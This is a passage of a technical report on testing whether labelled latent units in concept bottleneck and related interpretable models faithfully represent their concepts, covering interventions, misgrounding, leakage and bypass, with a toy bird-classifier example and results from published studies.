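# Causal tests of whether a designed latent variable means what its label says

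## Designed latent variables and the claims their labels make

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called latent variables. In an ordinary network, nobody decides beforehand what these variables stand for, so researchers have to find out after training. In some networks, designers assign particular variables to named properties, such as "red wing" or "positive sentiment", before or during training. Such a variable is a *designed latent variable*, or *unit*, and the property is its *concept*. The network is trained so that each unit follows its concept. A unit may be a single number or a vector.

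People build such networks so that a user can look at the units to see what an output depends on, and can correct a wrong output by correcting a unit. Both uses require the label to be right, which the designer's intention does not guarantee. Whether the label is right is an empirical question about the trained model, and the most direct way to answer it is to intervene by changing something and observing the effect.

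### Where designed units occur

The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts labelled concepts and then computes its output from those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that takes a photograph of a bird, estimates 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and uses the estimates to pick one of 200 species. They resized one layer of an existing network to have one neuron per concept, and added a training penalty that pulls each neuron towards the human annotation for its concept. The idea has spread quickly. The survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), *What's in the Bottle?*, covers two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025, and more than 80% of the papers it covers work on images alone.

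An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. In a *disentangled* autoencoder, each part of the code represents one factor of variation. The *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015) is an early example. Its training procedure forces chosen neurons to represent pose, lighting or shape. Changing the lighting neurons and rerunning the decoder then shows the same object under a different light.

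Prototype networks have looser labels. Knab and colleagues describe them as basing predictions on learned typical examples, without explicit concept predictions. One unit might hold the similarity between a patch of a new photograph and a red wing from a training photograph. The picture of the wing then serves as the label, and somebody still has to decide what it is an example of, such as redness, wings or a feather pattern.

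Language models can have a concept layer too. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), a layer of named neurons feeds into the choice of words, and a high value on the "sport" neuron should make the generated text sport-related. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has many more concepts. According to the company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its internal state into about 33,000 supervised concepts, about 100,000 concepts learned without supervision, and a residual for whatever remains. Only the supervised concepts count as designed units here.

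### Notation

The *encoder* g computes the units from the input x, z = g(x), and z_j is the unit for concept j. The *head* f computes the output from the units, y = f(z). In an autoencoder or other generator, the head is the decoder, and y is a picture or a text.

Many models add a *side channel*, an unlabelled path that lets information bypass the labelled units. The output is then y = f(z, r), where r, like z, comes from x. Some papers call r a residual. Models include side channels to improve accuracy, because a list of human concepts rarely contains everything a task requires. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that a wide range of published designs share this structure, whether r is a vector, a single number or a switch that selects a rule.

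The expression do(z_j = v) stands for an intervention. Run the encoder as usual, discard the value it computed for unit j, write v in its place, leave every other unit alone, and recompute the output:

y = f(z_1, …, v, …, z_k), with v in position j.

Setting z_j to v by intervention changes one number. In a model with a side channel, r keeps its value. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states this explicitly for its own design, where an intervention updates only the path from concepts to output. Collecting the inputs on which z_j happens to equal v is different because those inputs will share other features too (birds with red wings may also have thick beaks), and the comparison mixes the effects of all of them.

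Koh and colleagues stress that they intervene on the concept predicted inside the model, not on the concept in reality. Suppose that swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Making a healthy knee swell by injecting fluid would not give the patient arthritis. Yet a model may properly use swelling as evidence, and correcting its "swelling" unit may improve its diagnosis.

### Two claims in one label

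A label such as "red wing" looks like one statement about a unit, but it contains two, which concern different parts of the network.

The **encoder claim** is that z_j changes when, and only when, concept j changes in the input. For example, if concept j is the colour of a bird's wing, z_j should differ between two photographs that differ only in wing colour, and should be the same for two photographs that differ only in other ways, such as the background, the lighting or the shape of the beak.

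The **head claim** is that the output responds to z_j as it should respond to concept j. In a species classifier, raising "red wing" should favour species with red wings over those without, and should not affect the choice among red-winged species. In a decoder, it should make the wing red and change nothing else. How the output should respond has to be judged by a standard from outside the model. For a classifier, as the arthritis example shows, that standard is what the concept is evidence for, whether or not the concept is a cause.

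The usual training objective secures only half of the encoder claim, and only on the training data. As Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, training rewards z_j for containing everything about concept j but does not penalise it for containing other information. They note that, in the worst case, z_j could encode the whole input and still meet the objective perfectly, since concept j would be recoverable from it. Training therefore makes z_j a *sufficient* representation of the concept, while the label implies that it is also *minimal*.

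### Why accurate concepts settle neither claim

The standard evidence for a label is concept accuracy, the share of held-out inputs on which the unit agrees with a human annotation. Koh and colleagues report concept errors of about 3% on birds, and they treat high concept accuracy as a sign that interventions will be valid. They argue that perfect accuracy across all possible inputs would align the unit with the concept, but a test set is a small sample of those inputs, usually with the same regularities as the training set. In a footnote, they grant that a model with spurious correlations can score well on a skewed test set.

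The bird photographs come from CUB-200-2011, the standard benchmark for these models, in which a single annotator marked the concepts in each image. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues replaced these marks with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows are marked as having black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, so all images of a species have the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model that recognises the species can therefore look up its concepts in a table and reach 100% concept accuracy without checking the image for any of them.

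They also measured how often the species-level labels match the original annotations of individual images. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, because legs disappear behind branches, males and females differ, and annotators make mistakes. An encoder that reported exactly what the annotator recorded for each image would therefore score about 82% against the species-level labels. Their concept bottleneck model scored nearly 95%. Annotator error may explain some of the gap, since the encoder could be right where the annotator was wrong. But restricting the comparison to annotations marked as certain raises agreement only to 84%, so annotator error cannot be the main explanation, and a good part of the model's score must come from information about the species.

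Concept accuracy provides no evidence about the head claim, because it is calculated from g without using f. Koh and colleagues replaced the head of their arthritis model with a simpler one. In the versions whose encoder is trained separately, concept accuracy was unchanged by construction and task accuracy was similar, but correcting the concepts helped less. They concluded that the two accuracies "alone are insufficient" to predict how well interventions will work.

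Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave a general version of this warning in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Researchers often trust the explanations given by "inherently interpretable" models more than explanations produced after a model is trained. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that should be verified before anyone relies on it, using the same tests as for any other explanation. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights parts of a text. Many people treated the weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

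The warning rests on a distinction between *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and *plausibility*, how convincing people find it. A judge who sees a reoffending prediction with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human gold labels, which record what people think the model ought to do. Concept accuracy is measured against such labels. Their rule cannot hold quite as strictly for designed units, because the encoder claim is partly about the world, and somebody has to establish whether the wing is red. But it explains why agreement with annotators is such weak evidence about how the model works. They also expect that no explanation will be faithful everywhere, and ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather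 than as a yes or no. The "only when" in the encoder claim is likewise best read as a standard for measuring how far a unit deviates from it.

### Three faults in a bird classifier

This report uses one invented example from here on. A classifier sorts bird photographs into four species. Species A and B have red wings, and species C and D have brown ones. One unit is labeled "red wing". Its score runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "present". Other units for bill and tail help to tell A from B and C from D, though imperfectly. In nearly all the photographs, A and B appear over water and C and D over land.

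In a sound version of the model, the encoder computes the score from the wing, and the head uses that score to separate A and B from C and D. Each of the three faulty versions below can match the sound one in concept accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

**Misgrounding** occurs when the encoder computes a unit from something other than the labelled property, which makes the encoder claim false. In the misgrounded classifier, the "red wing" unit is computed from the water background. Its score is right as long as the birds appear in their usual places, but it drops when species A is photographed on a lawn and rises when species C is photographed on a pond.

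The problem can also affect the head, as Saralajew and colleagues point out for real models. A head trained on the encoder's own scores learns to use them as evidence of whatever they track. If a user then inspects the wing and corrects the score, the corrected value means something different from the scores the head was trained on.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues reported the first evidence of misgrounding in concept bottleneck models. They computed saliency maps, which show which pixels influence a unit. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. They cautioned that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to this purpose. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) also notes that such findings came from data labeled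 by species, where every image of a species has the same concept labels, and might not carry over to data with labels for each image.

Saralajew and colleagues have since largely addressed both worries. They built a model in which each concept score comes from one patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace the score without a saliency method, and trained it once with each kind of label. With species-level labels, the patch lay near the right body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was inferring the rest of the bird from the head, which is the best clue to the species. With image-level labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. The kind of label therefore matters a great deal, but tail and leg concepts still reached only 8% and 4%, so better labels alone are evidently not enough. Co-occurrence is another cause. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck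 Models* (2024) reports that concepts which often appear in the same images get confused, so that the model predicts one from the other's region.

Backgrounds, which caused the problem in the toy model, seem to matter less in the real models. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of scenery for training and reshuffled the scenery for testing. Concept error was about 7%, compared with 3% for their models trained on the original photographs. The two figures come from different training sets, so the rise is only a rough guide to the effect of backgrounds. Each concept also occurred in several species, and so against several backgrounds, whereas in the toy model the water goes with the red wing itself.

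**Leakage** occurs when a unit carries information beyond its concept and the head uses that information. In the leaky classifier, the unit does respond to the wing, but it outputs 0.95 for species A and 0.75 for species B. Both scores count as "present", and both are correct, but the head has learned that a score above 0.85 means A. B's wing is as red as A's, so the unit varies when its concept does not, which violates the "only when" half of the encoder claim. The head claim also fails, because the output responds to a difference unrelated to red wings. If the head ignored the difference between 0.95 and 0.75, the extra information would not affect the prediction and would not count as leakage.

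Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays through a single concept, and compared them with an "oracle" that received the concept's true value. The model whose encoder and head were trained jointly beat the oracle on all ten concepts they tried. For one concept, its typical error on the grading scale was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the oracle. A unit that encoded only the concept's value could not have beaten the oracle, so the unit must have carried other information too.

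**Bypass** is a fault where the model computes its output with little use of the unit. In the bypassed classifier, the encoder scores "red wing" correctly for every bird, but the head relies on a side channel that carries the species and gives the "red wing" unit a weight close to zero. The encoder claim is therefore true, but the head claim is false. A user who looks at the scores sees a correct description of the bird that had almost no effect on the output. A side channel makes bypass easy, but a head can also give little weight to one unit because it uses other labelled units that correlate with it.

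Bypass occurs even when it is unnecessary. Debot and Marra trained several designs on a task in which the concepts, the values of two handwritten digits, fully determine the output, their sum. Designs trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the side channel, including those whose heads could have computed the sum from the digits. Saralajew and colleagues studied concept embedding models, a popular variant that keeps a vector behind each visible concept score. The model identified the correct species for 77% of the birds. A simple classifier reached 70% using only the visible scores and 75% using the vectors, so most of the information missing from the scores was in the vectors, where a user would not find it.

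Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the model's concept module, which is some reassurance about the residual. But the module includes the 100,000 discovered concepts, so the figure doesn't show how much of the output depends on concepts labelled by design.

### Four tests

Four interventions provide evidence about the two claims. Each intervention's *on-target effect* is the change it causes in what the label names, and any other change it causes is an *off-target effect*.

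| Test | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter measures | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept intervention | The unit's value, set by hand: do(z_j = v) | Whether the output moves as it should for that value of the concept, and what else moves | Head claim |
| Ablation | The unit's contribution, replaced with zero, the unit's average or a random draw | How much the output changes or worsens without it | Head claim, in its weaker form: that the output depends on the unit at all |
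| Swap test | The unit's value on one input, exchanged for its value on another | Whether the output takes on the other input's concept and keeps everything else | Head claim, and indirectly the encoder claim, since the encoder computed the inserted value |
| Counterfactual edit | One property of the input, with the rest held fixed | Whether the unit changes when its own concept changes, and stays put when another property does | Encoder claim; both claims together if the experimenter also records the output |

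## Setting a concept by hand and watching the prediction

Koh and colleagues proposed concept interventions so that, for example, a radiologist who notices that a model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur could correct that one value and get a better diagnosis. The same operation also tests the head. If the head uses each unit as its label suggests, correcting the units' values should improve its outputs.

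### The procedure

Write c_j for the true value of concept j on a given input, as annotators recorded it. The experimenter takes a held-out set of inputs and does the following:

1. Run the encoder on each input to obtain the units, z = g(x).
2. Choose a set of concepts to correct.
3. For each chosen concept, write c_j in place of z_j, and leave the other units alone.
4. Run the head on the resulting mixture of true and predicted values, and compare the output with the right answer.
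5. Repeat with larger sets, and plot the average error against the number of corrected concepts.

The plot is a correction curve. Its left end shows the model's ordinary error, and its right end shows the head's error when it receives only true values. Koh and colleagues call the source of these values an oracle. In their experiments, the oracle is the dataset's annotations.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes a model that grades knee arthritis in X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as the narrowing of the joint space. The researchers replaced the model's predicted concept values with the true ones, following an order they had chosen on validation data and used for every X-ray. Correcting two concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Since most of the true values came from a single radiologist, the researchers suggested that a radiologist and a model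 might do better together than either does alone, but said that only studies with people could settle it.

### What the head saw in training

The size of the gain depends on how the designer trained the model. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes:

- In *independent* training, the head learns from the true concept values, and the encoder learns separately to predict them. The head first meets the encoder's predictions at test time.
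- In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first. The head then learns from the encoder's predictions, including its mistakes.
- In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the encoder move the units away from their concepts where that helps the task.

A correction feeds true concept values to the head, and only an independently trained head was trained on true values. The knee results fit this. The independent model had the largest error of the three without corrections (0.435, against 0.418 for the other two) but the smallest when all ten concepts were corrected. A joint model with λ reduced to 0.01 did slightly worse with true concept values than with its own predicted ones.

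### Why the inserted value is often a percentile

For the knee model, the experimenter can copy the true value directly into the unit. In the sequential and joint bird models, the head takes *logits* as input. A logit ℓ is an unbounded number that the logistic function converts into a probability, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). A logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. An annotation of "present" corresponds to a probability of 1, which no finite logit produces.

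The experimenter has to choose a value for each logit they set. The head that predicts the bird species multiplies each logit by a weight and adds up the results, so a value of 40 in a unit that normally stays between −5 and 5 would outweigh all the others. To stay within the range seen in training, Koh and colleagues collected each unit's logits over the training set and inserted the 95th percentile for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

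They called this solution ad hoc, and it can be unreliable for rare concepts. If a concept is present in 5% of the photographs, the 95th percentile of even a perfect unit lies on the border between its "absent" and "present" values. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual preparation of the bird data, which keeps any concept found in at least 10 of the 200 species, or 5%, so the rarest concepts are close to that border. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same two percentiles.

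On the bird images, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, assuming that a person asked about the wing would name its colour instead of answering a separate question for each colour. They chose the groups in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected, and the independent model again improved the most.

Correcting concepts did not improve the joint model's predictions, although the model had the lowest task error of the three (about 20%, against 24%) and the lowest concept error (3.1%, against 3.4%). This shows even more clearly than the simplified knee head that task and concept accuracy are poor guides to the effect of interventions. The failure was partly due to the replacement values. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model whose head read probabilities, which removed the need for percentiles. Corrections worked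 better in that model, though its initial error was higher, at 22%. A flat curve can therefore result from the values inserted, so it doesn't prove that the head ignores the concept.

### How the experimenter's choices shape the curve

Shin and colleagues measured how much the curve depends on the order in which concepts are corrected. On the bird dataset, halving the task error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. The model was the same in both cases, so the steeper curve came from the order of corrections.

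When one query corrected every concept in a group, halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order, or 7 when the most uncertain groups came first. For the same number of corrected concepts, choosing concepts individually from any group reduced the error more than correcting whole groups. Shin and colleagues suggest that this is because concepts in the same group add little information to one another.

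The most damaging choice of value was a common one: setting a concept to zero when the photograph doesn't show that body part. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs where the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have had no effect. The error kept rising as they intervened on more concepts, and reached more than seven times its initial level. A black tern still has black wings when they are out of view, so setting "black wings" to zero counts as evidence against the right species. Koh and colleagues had avoided this problem by correcting only visible concepts.

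Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the linear head with a set of small decision trees that treat each concept as on or off. A correction then sets a concept to exactly 0 or 1 instead of a percentile. On bird photographs with reshuffled backgrounds, the trees needed 7 corrections, each covering up to three concepts, to match what the linear head achieved after 30. Shen and colleagues attribute this to both the binary values and the order in which the trees suggest concepts. But they also changed the head, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

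The error that remains after correcting every concept depends on the data. Shin and colleagues' models had 0% error on the bird data, but about 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with medical concepts. On artificial data, where the researchers could hide concepts from the model, the remaining error was 0% when no relevant concepts were missing and about 13% when half were.

The labels almost guarantee the bird result, because every bird of a species gets the same ones. Together the 112 labels identify the species, so a head that has learned which labels go with which species can predict it from them. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, and the majority vote assigns black underparts to all of them. For the few with white underparts, Shin and colleagues found that an intervention reduced the error only when it changed the value to "black", which matches the species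 label but is wrong for the photograph.

This weakness affects much of the literature. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lists the datasets behind 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, and 72 of the papers use these birds. It offers generated data instead, such as drawings of robots, where the experimenter sets the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts. Because the rule is known, the experimenter can check whether the head responds to each part as it should. The head claim requires that it does, and a correction curve on the birds cannot show this.

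### Curves from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers mostly use correction curves to compare designs. Almudévar and colleagues followed the original protocol and found that ordinary concept bottleneck models may make more errors when several concepts are corrected. Shin and colleagues had found the same problem on the skin photographs for every training regime except the independent one. The next section explains how leakage can make a true value harmful. Almudévar and colleagues' own design, which penalises extra information in the units, generally gave the best curves. The designs' curves were nearly indistinguishable on AwA2, a set of animal photographs where none of the models carried much extra information.

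*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily with each corrected group in models trained under a related penalty. Models whose units pass only a 0 or a 1 to the head started with far lower accuracy and gained little from the first few corrections, but reached high accuracy by the end.

Marcou and colleagues apply the test to a model with a side channel, but they change what an intervention does. Their model learns how the units and the residual vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model also shifts the residual and any related units towards the values that usually accompany the corrected one. This may well help a user who wants a better prediction, but it is no longer do(z_j = v), which holds r and the other units fixed. The change in the output now combines the effect of the corrected unit with the effects of these other shifts, so a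 good curve is weaker evidence about what the head does with that unit.

Marcou and colleagues also train for the test. One term in their objective penalises wrong predictions after all known concepts have received their true values. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, had earlier turned the curve into a quantity that a training procedure can maximise. In the notation used here, with t for the right answer, L for the prediction loss and z′ for the units after replacement, it is

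intervenability = E[ L(f(z), t) − L(f(z′), t) ],

the average reduction in loss that the replacements bring. The average runs over inputs and over any rule for choosing concepts and values, and random subsets with true values give back the original test.

Laguna and colleagues used this measure to fine-tune ordinary networks with no designed units. To intervene on such a network, they trained a separate classifier to predict the concepts from its internal state, then searched for a nearby state for which the classifier predicted the desired values. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks were more intervenable than concept bottleneck models. A network evidently does not need labelled units to respond strongly to corrections, so a strong response can hardly establish that a unit's label is right.

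### Deliberately wrong values

Setting a concept to its correct value can't show whether the head uses it if the encoder already got it right. In the bypassed bird classifier, the "red wing" score is correct on every photograph, and the head barely uses it. There is nothing to correct, so the curve is flat, but it would be just as flat for a sound classifier with an equally accurate encoder.

Setting a concept to a wrong value distinguishes the sound model from the bypassed one. If the experimenter takes a photograph of red-winged species A and sets "red wing" to 0, the sound model should switch to one of the brown-winged species, while the bypassed model will usually still output A. The experimenter can run this test on every photograph, however accurate the encoder is.

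Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, drew both curves for three models on datasets of birds, animals and faces. The first two were a standard concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector. The third was the standard model with an extra training term that sorts the encoder's image filters into groups with similar activity. On the birds, the grouped model and the embedding model started at almost the same accuracy (68.7% and 68.8%), but the grouped model gained more from true concept values and lost more from false ones. The other two datasets showed a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues argue that greater capacity alone would not explain the larger loss, and that the grouped model probably bypasses its concepts less.

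They call the result responsiveness and write that it "should not be interpreted as a direct causal measurement of information leakage". Each curve also comes from a single training run. They further suggest that models with higher scores for well-organised filters respond more strongly. This fits the comparison with the embedding model but not the one with the standard model. The standard model scored lower than the grouped model on all three datasets, yet the grouped model's gain from true values only approached the standard model's.

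A fall in accuracy also shows only that the head depends on the units, not that it depends on them in the right way. If a false "red wing" changed the prediction from species A to species B, accuracy would fall just as much as if it changed the prediction to C, although only a change to C or D fits the label. Setting many units wrong at once produces combinations that no bird has, and the head's response to those may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Changing one unit at a time and recording how the prediction changes is more informative.

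### Why correction cannot detect misgrounding

Both kinds of curve test the head, but they provide almost no evidence about how the encoder computes the unit. For example, suppose the toy classifier is given 100 photographs, 50 of red-winged birds (species A and B) and 50 of brown-winged birds (species C and D), and an output counts as correct if it falls in the right pair. The head was trained on true labels, so it predicts the red-winged pair when the unit is 1 and the brown-winged pair when it is 0.

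The misgrounded encoder outputs 1 whenever it detects water. Of the red-winged birds, 45 are over water and 5 on land, and of the brown-winged birds, 5 are over water and 45 on land. Its output therefore agrees with the label on 90 photographs. The other encoder reads the wing but makes random mistakes on 5 birds of each kind, so it also agrees with the label on 90.

| | Encoder reads the background | Encoder reads the wing, with random errors |
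|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Task accuracy, no intervention | 90% | 90% |
| Task accuracy, true values inserted | 100% | 100% |
| Task accuracy, wrong values inserted | 0% | 0% |

The results are identical because the intervention replaces the encoder's value in the unit with the true label, so the head receives the same input whichever encoder is used. Before the intervention, accuracy depends on how often the encoder is wrong, not on why. Sequential training would not distinguish the encoders either, because both would supply the head with values that match the wing 90% of the time, and the head would learn the same rule from each.

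The same is true of models with many units. In a model without a side channel, the experimenter can calculate every point on the curve from the predicted concept values, the true concept values and the right answers, without the photographs. Two encoders that predict the same concept values for the same photographs must therefore produce the same curve, even if one of them uses the background instead of the wing. The ten photographs that needed correction would reveal that encoder's reliance on the background, since each shows a bird outside its usual surroundings, but the curve averages over them.

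A model with a misgrounded unit can even look more responsive to correction than one whose unit matches its label. Suppose that in a new set of photographs, half of the birds of each kind are over water. The background reader is now right 50% of the time, and correction raises this to 100%, a gain of 50 points. The wing reader still goes from 90% to 100%, a gain of 10 points. To tell the two encoders apart, the experimenter has to change the photograph and watch the unit, for instance by moving a red-winged bird from the pond to a lawn.

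### Corrections made by people

Unlike an oracle, which can supply the true value of every concept, the experts and lay people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) made only two or three interventions on average. Their changes often made the concept values more accurate, but task accuracy did not improve correspondingly.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test, with 705 participants in two studies. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with the help of concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, people told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest. The model in each study had six concepts and an independently trained linear head. Each participant classified ten items, eight of which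 the model got right.

Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with the detected concepts, or the answer with detected concepts that the participant could change. In the last condition, the model updated its answer after each change. The participants then gave their own answers, and the table shows how often these were right.

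| | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. But seeing the concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. On the sparrows, people did significantly better with either concept display than with no help, but not with the answer alone. Neither display was significantly better than the answer alone.

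People mostly used the controls as intended. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With the emails, where the presence of a concept is more a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. But about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

Bogani and colleagues see a benefit from interaction in the sparrow study. Participants were right on 88% of the items where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. When the researchers excluded people who never changed anything, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86%, just significantly higher than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). More motivated people may both edit more and classify better. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains everything, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

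That reply has some force, though motivation might matter more in a task where people can determine the concept by looking carefully at the picture. The randomized comparison, between fixed and editable concepts, shows a difference of one point for the sparrows and none for the emails. For these tasks, the evidence that seeing the concepts helps people is stronger than the evidence that correcting them does.

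## When a concept carries more than its label says

In the leaky version of the bird classifier, the encoder gives "red wing" a score of 0.95 for species A and 0.75 for species B, and the head predicts A for any score above 0.85. The classifier therefore gets every concept and species right on red-winged birds. But if a user looks at a photograph of species B, agrees that the wing is red, and enters the true value of 1, the output switches from B to A, even though confirming a correct concept should change nothing.

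| Species | Encoder's score | Output | Output after setting the score to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | A | A |
| B | 0.75 | B | A |

If the two species are equally common, entering true values cuts accuracy on red-winged birds from 100% to 50%. Choosing another value doesn't help, because 0.95 selects A, 0.75 selects B, and their average lies on the border. The user can't enter "red wing" without also entering information about the species. Deliberately wrong values wouldn't expose the fault either, since setting the score to 0 still changes the prediction to a brown-winged species, as it should.

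### How the idea developed

The early signs came from the knee X-ray models already described. The weakly supervised model of Koh and colleagues (2020) performed slightly worse when given the true concept values, and the models of Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) outperformed their oracle.

According to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that a head can use a unit's continuous value to learn about the task or about other concepts. The unit has room for this extra information because a probability can take many values, while a yes-or-no concept needs only two. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work for the finding that sequential training leaks about as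 much as joint training. Leakage can therefore arise even when the encoder is trained without the task.

One remedy that Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) is a "hard" model, which rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. In the toy classifier, 0.95 and 0.75 both become 1, which removes the code. A rounded unit can still carry extra information, but only by getting its concept wrong on some inputs, which measuring concept accuracy would reveal. Another remedy is a side channel. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) describe its purpose as absorbing the task information that the concepts miss. The drawback is that part of the prediction then bypasses the units.

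### The condition that training leaves out

Almudévar and colleagues express the problem in terms of mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, measured here in bits, and it is zero when the two are independent. Concept training raises I(Z_j; C_j), the information that unit j holds about its concept. This makes the unit sufficient. To be minimal as well, it would also have to satisfy

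I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0.

This condition means that once the concept's value is known, the input provides no further information about the unit. The leaky classifier violates it. Given that the wing is red, the photograph still determines whether the score is 0.95 or 0.75, which is one bit of information if A and B are equally common.

The same condition decides whether an intervention has a well-defined value to insert. To work out what the model would predict if concept j had the value α, one has to average over the values that the unit takes when the concept is α:

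p(y | c_j = α, x) = ∬ p(y | z_j, z_other) p(z_j | c_j = α) p(z_other | x) dz_j dz_other.

An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no component that supplies the middle factor, p(z_j | c_j = α), because its units depend on the whole input. The 95th percentile used for "present" is a substitute for this distribution. Almudévar and colleagues object that the usual substitution also conflicts with Bayes' rule, since it ignores how often the unit takes each value. An experimenter could estimate the distribution from data, but in the leaky classifier the estimate for "red wing" would be split evenly between 0.95 and 0.75, so sampling from it would amount to guessing the species.

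The *minimal concept bottleneck model* adds a penalty on the squared distance between each unit and a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The encoder also adds random noise to each unit, which makes it hard for the head to use small differences around the target. An intervention sets a unit to its target.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the design by withholding some image properties from the concept list and measuring how much information the units carried about them beyond what the listed concepts explain. The table gives this information as a share of the uncertainty about each withheld property, averaged over the properties relevant to the task. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects with known properties, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

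| | Revealed by ordinary model | Revealed by minimal model, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The Shapes3D result is the toy example on a larger scale. The task was to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts gave little information about it. Models that turn each concept into a yes or no before passing it to the head reached only about 30% accuracy. The ordinary model reached 100%, so nearly all of its success came from information its labels didn't cover, even though its concept accuracy was also 100%. A weaker penalty reduced the measured leakage to 2.5% without lowering task accuracy. The shape was evidently still getting through, which shows that this measure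 detects only leakage about the properties it was set up to look for.

The units also retained information about properties irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, the ordinary model's units removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, and even the weakest penalty reduced this to zero. The penalty was much less effective on photographs. The improvement on birds was about as large as the reported variation, and on CIFAR-10 most of the extra information remained.

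### Scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish between information about the task and information about other concepts, and define a score for each. Writing t for the right answer and H for entropy, the total uncertainty in a variable, the *concepts-task leakage* of unit j is

CTL_j = max(0, [I(z_j; t) − I(c_j; t)] / H(t)).

This score is how much more information the unit carries about the answer than its concept does, as a share of the answer's total information. If the four toy species are equally common, the answer contains 2 bits. The true concept splits the species into two pairs, which provides 1 bit. Suppose the leaky unit outputs 0.05 for both brown-winged species. It then separates A, B and the brown-winged pair, which provides 1.5 bits, so the score is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25.

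*Interconcept leakage* makes the same comparison between pairs of units:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(z_i; z_j)/√(H(z_i)H(z_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

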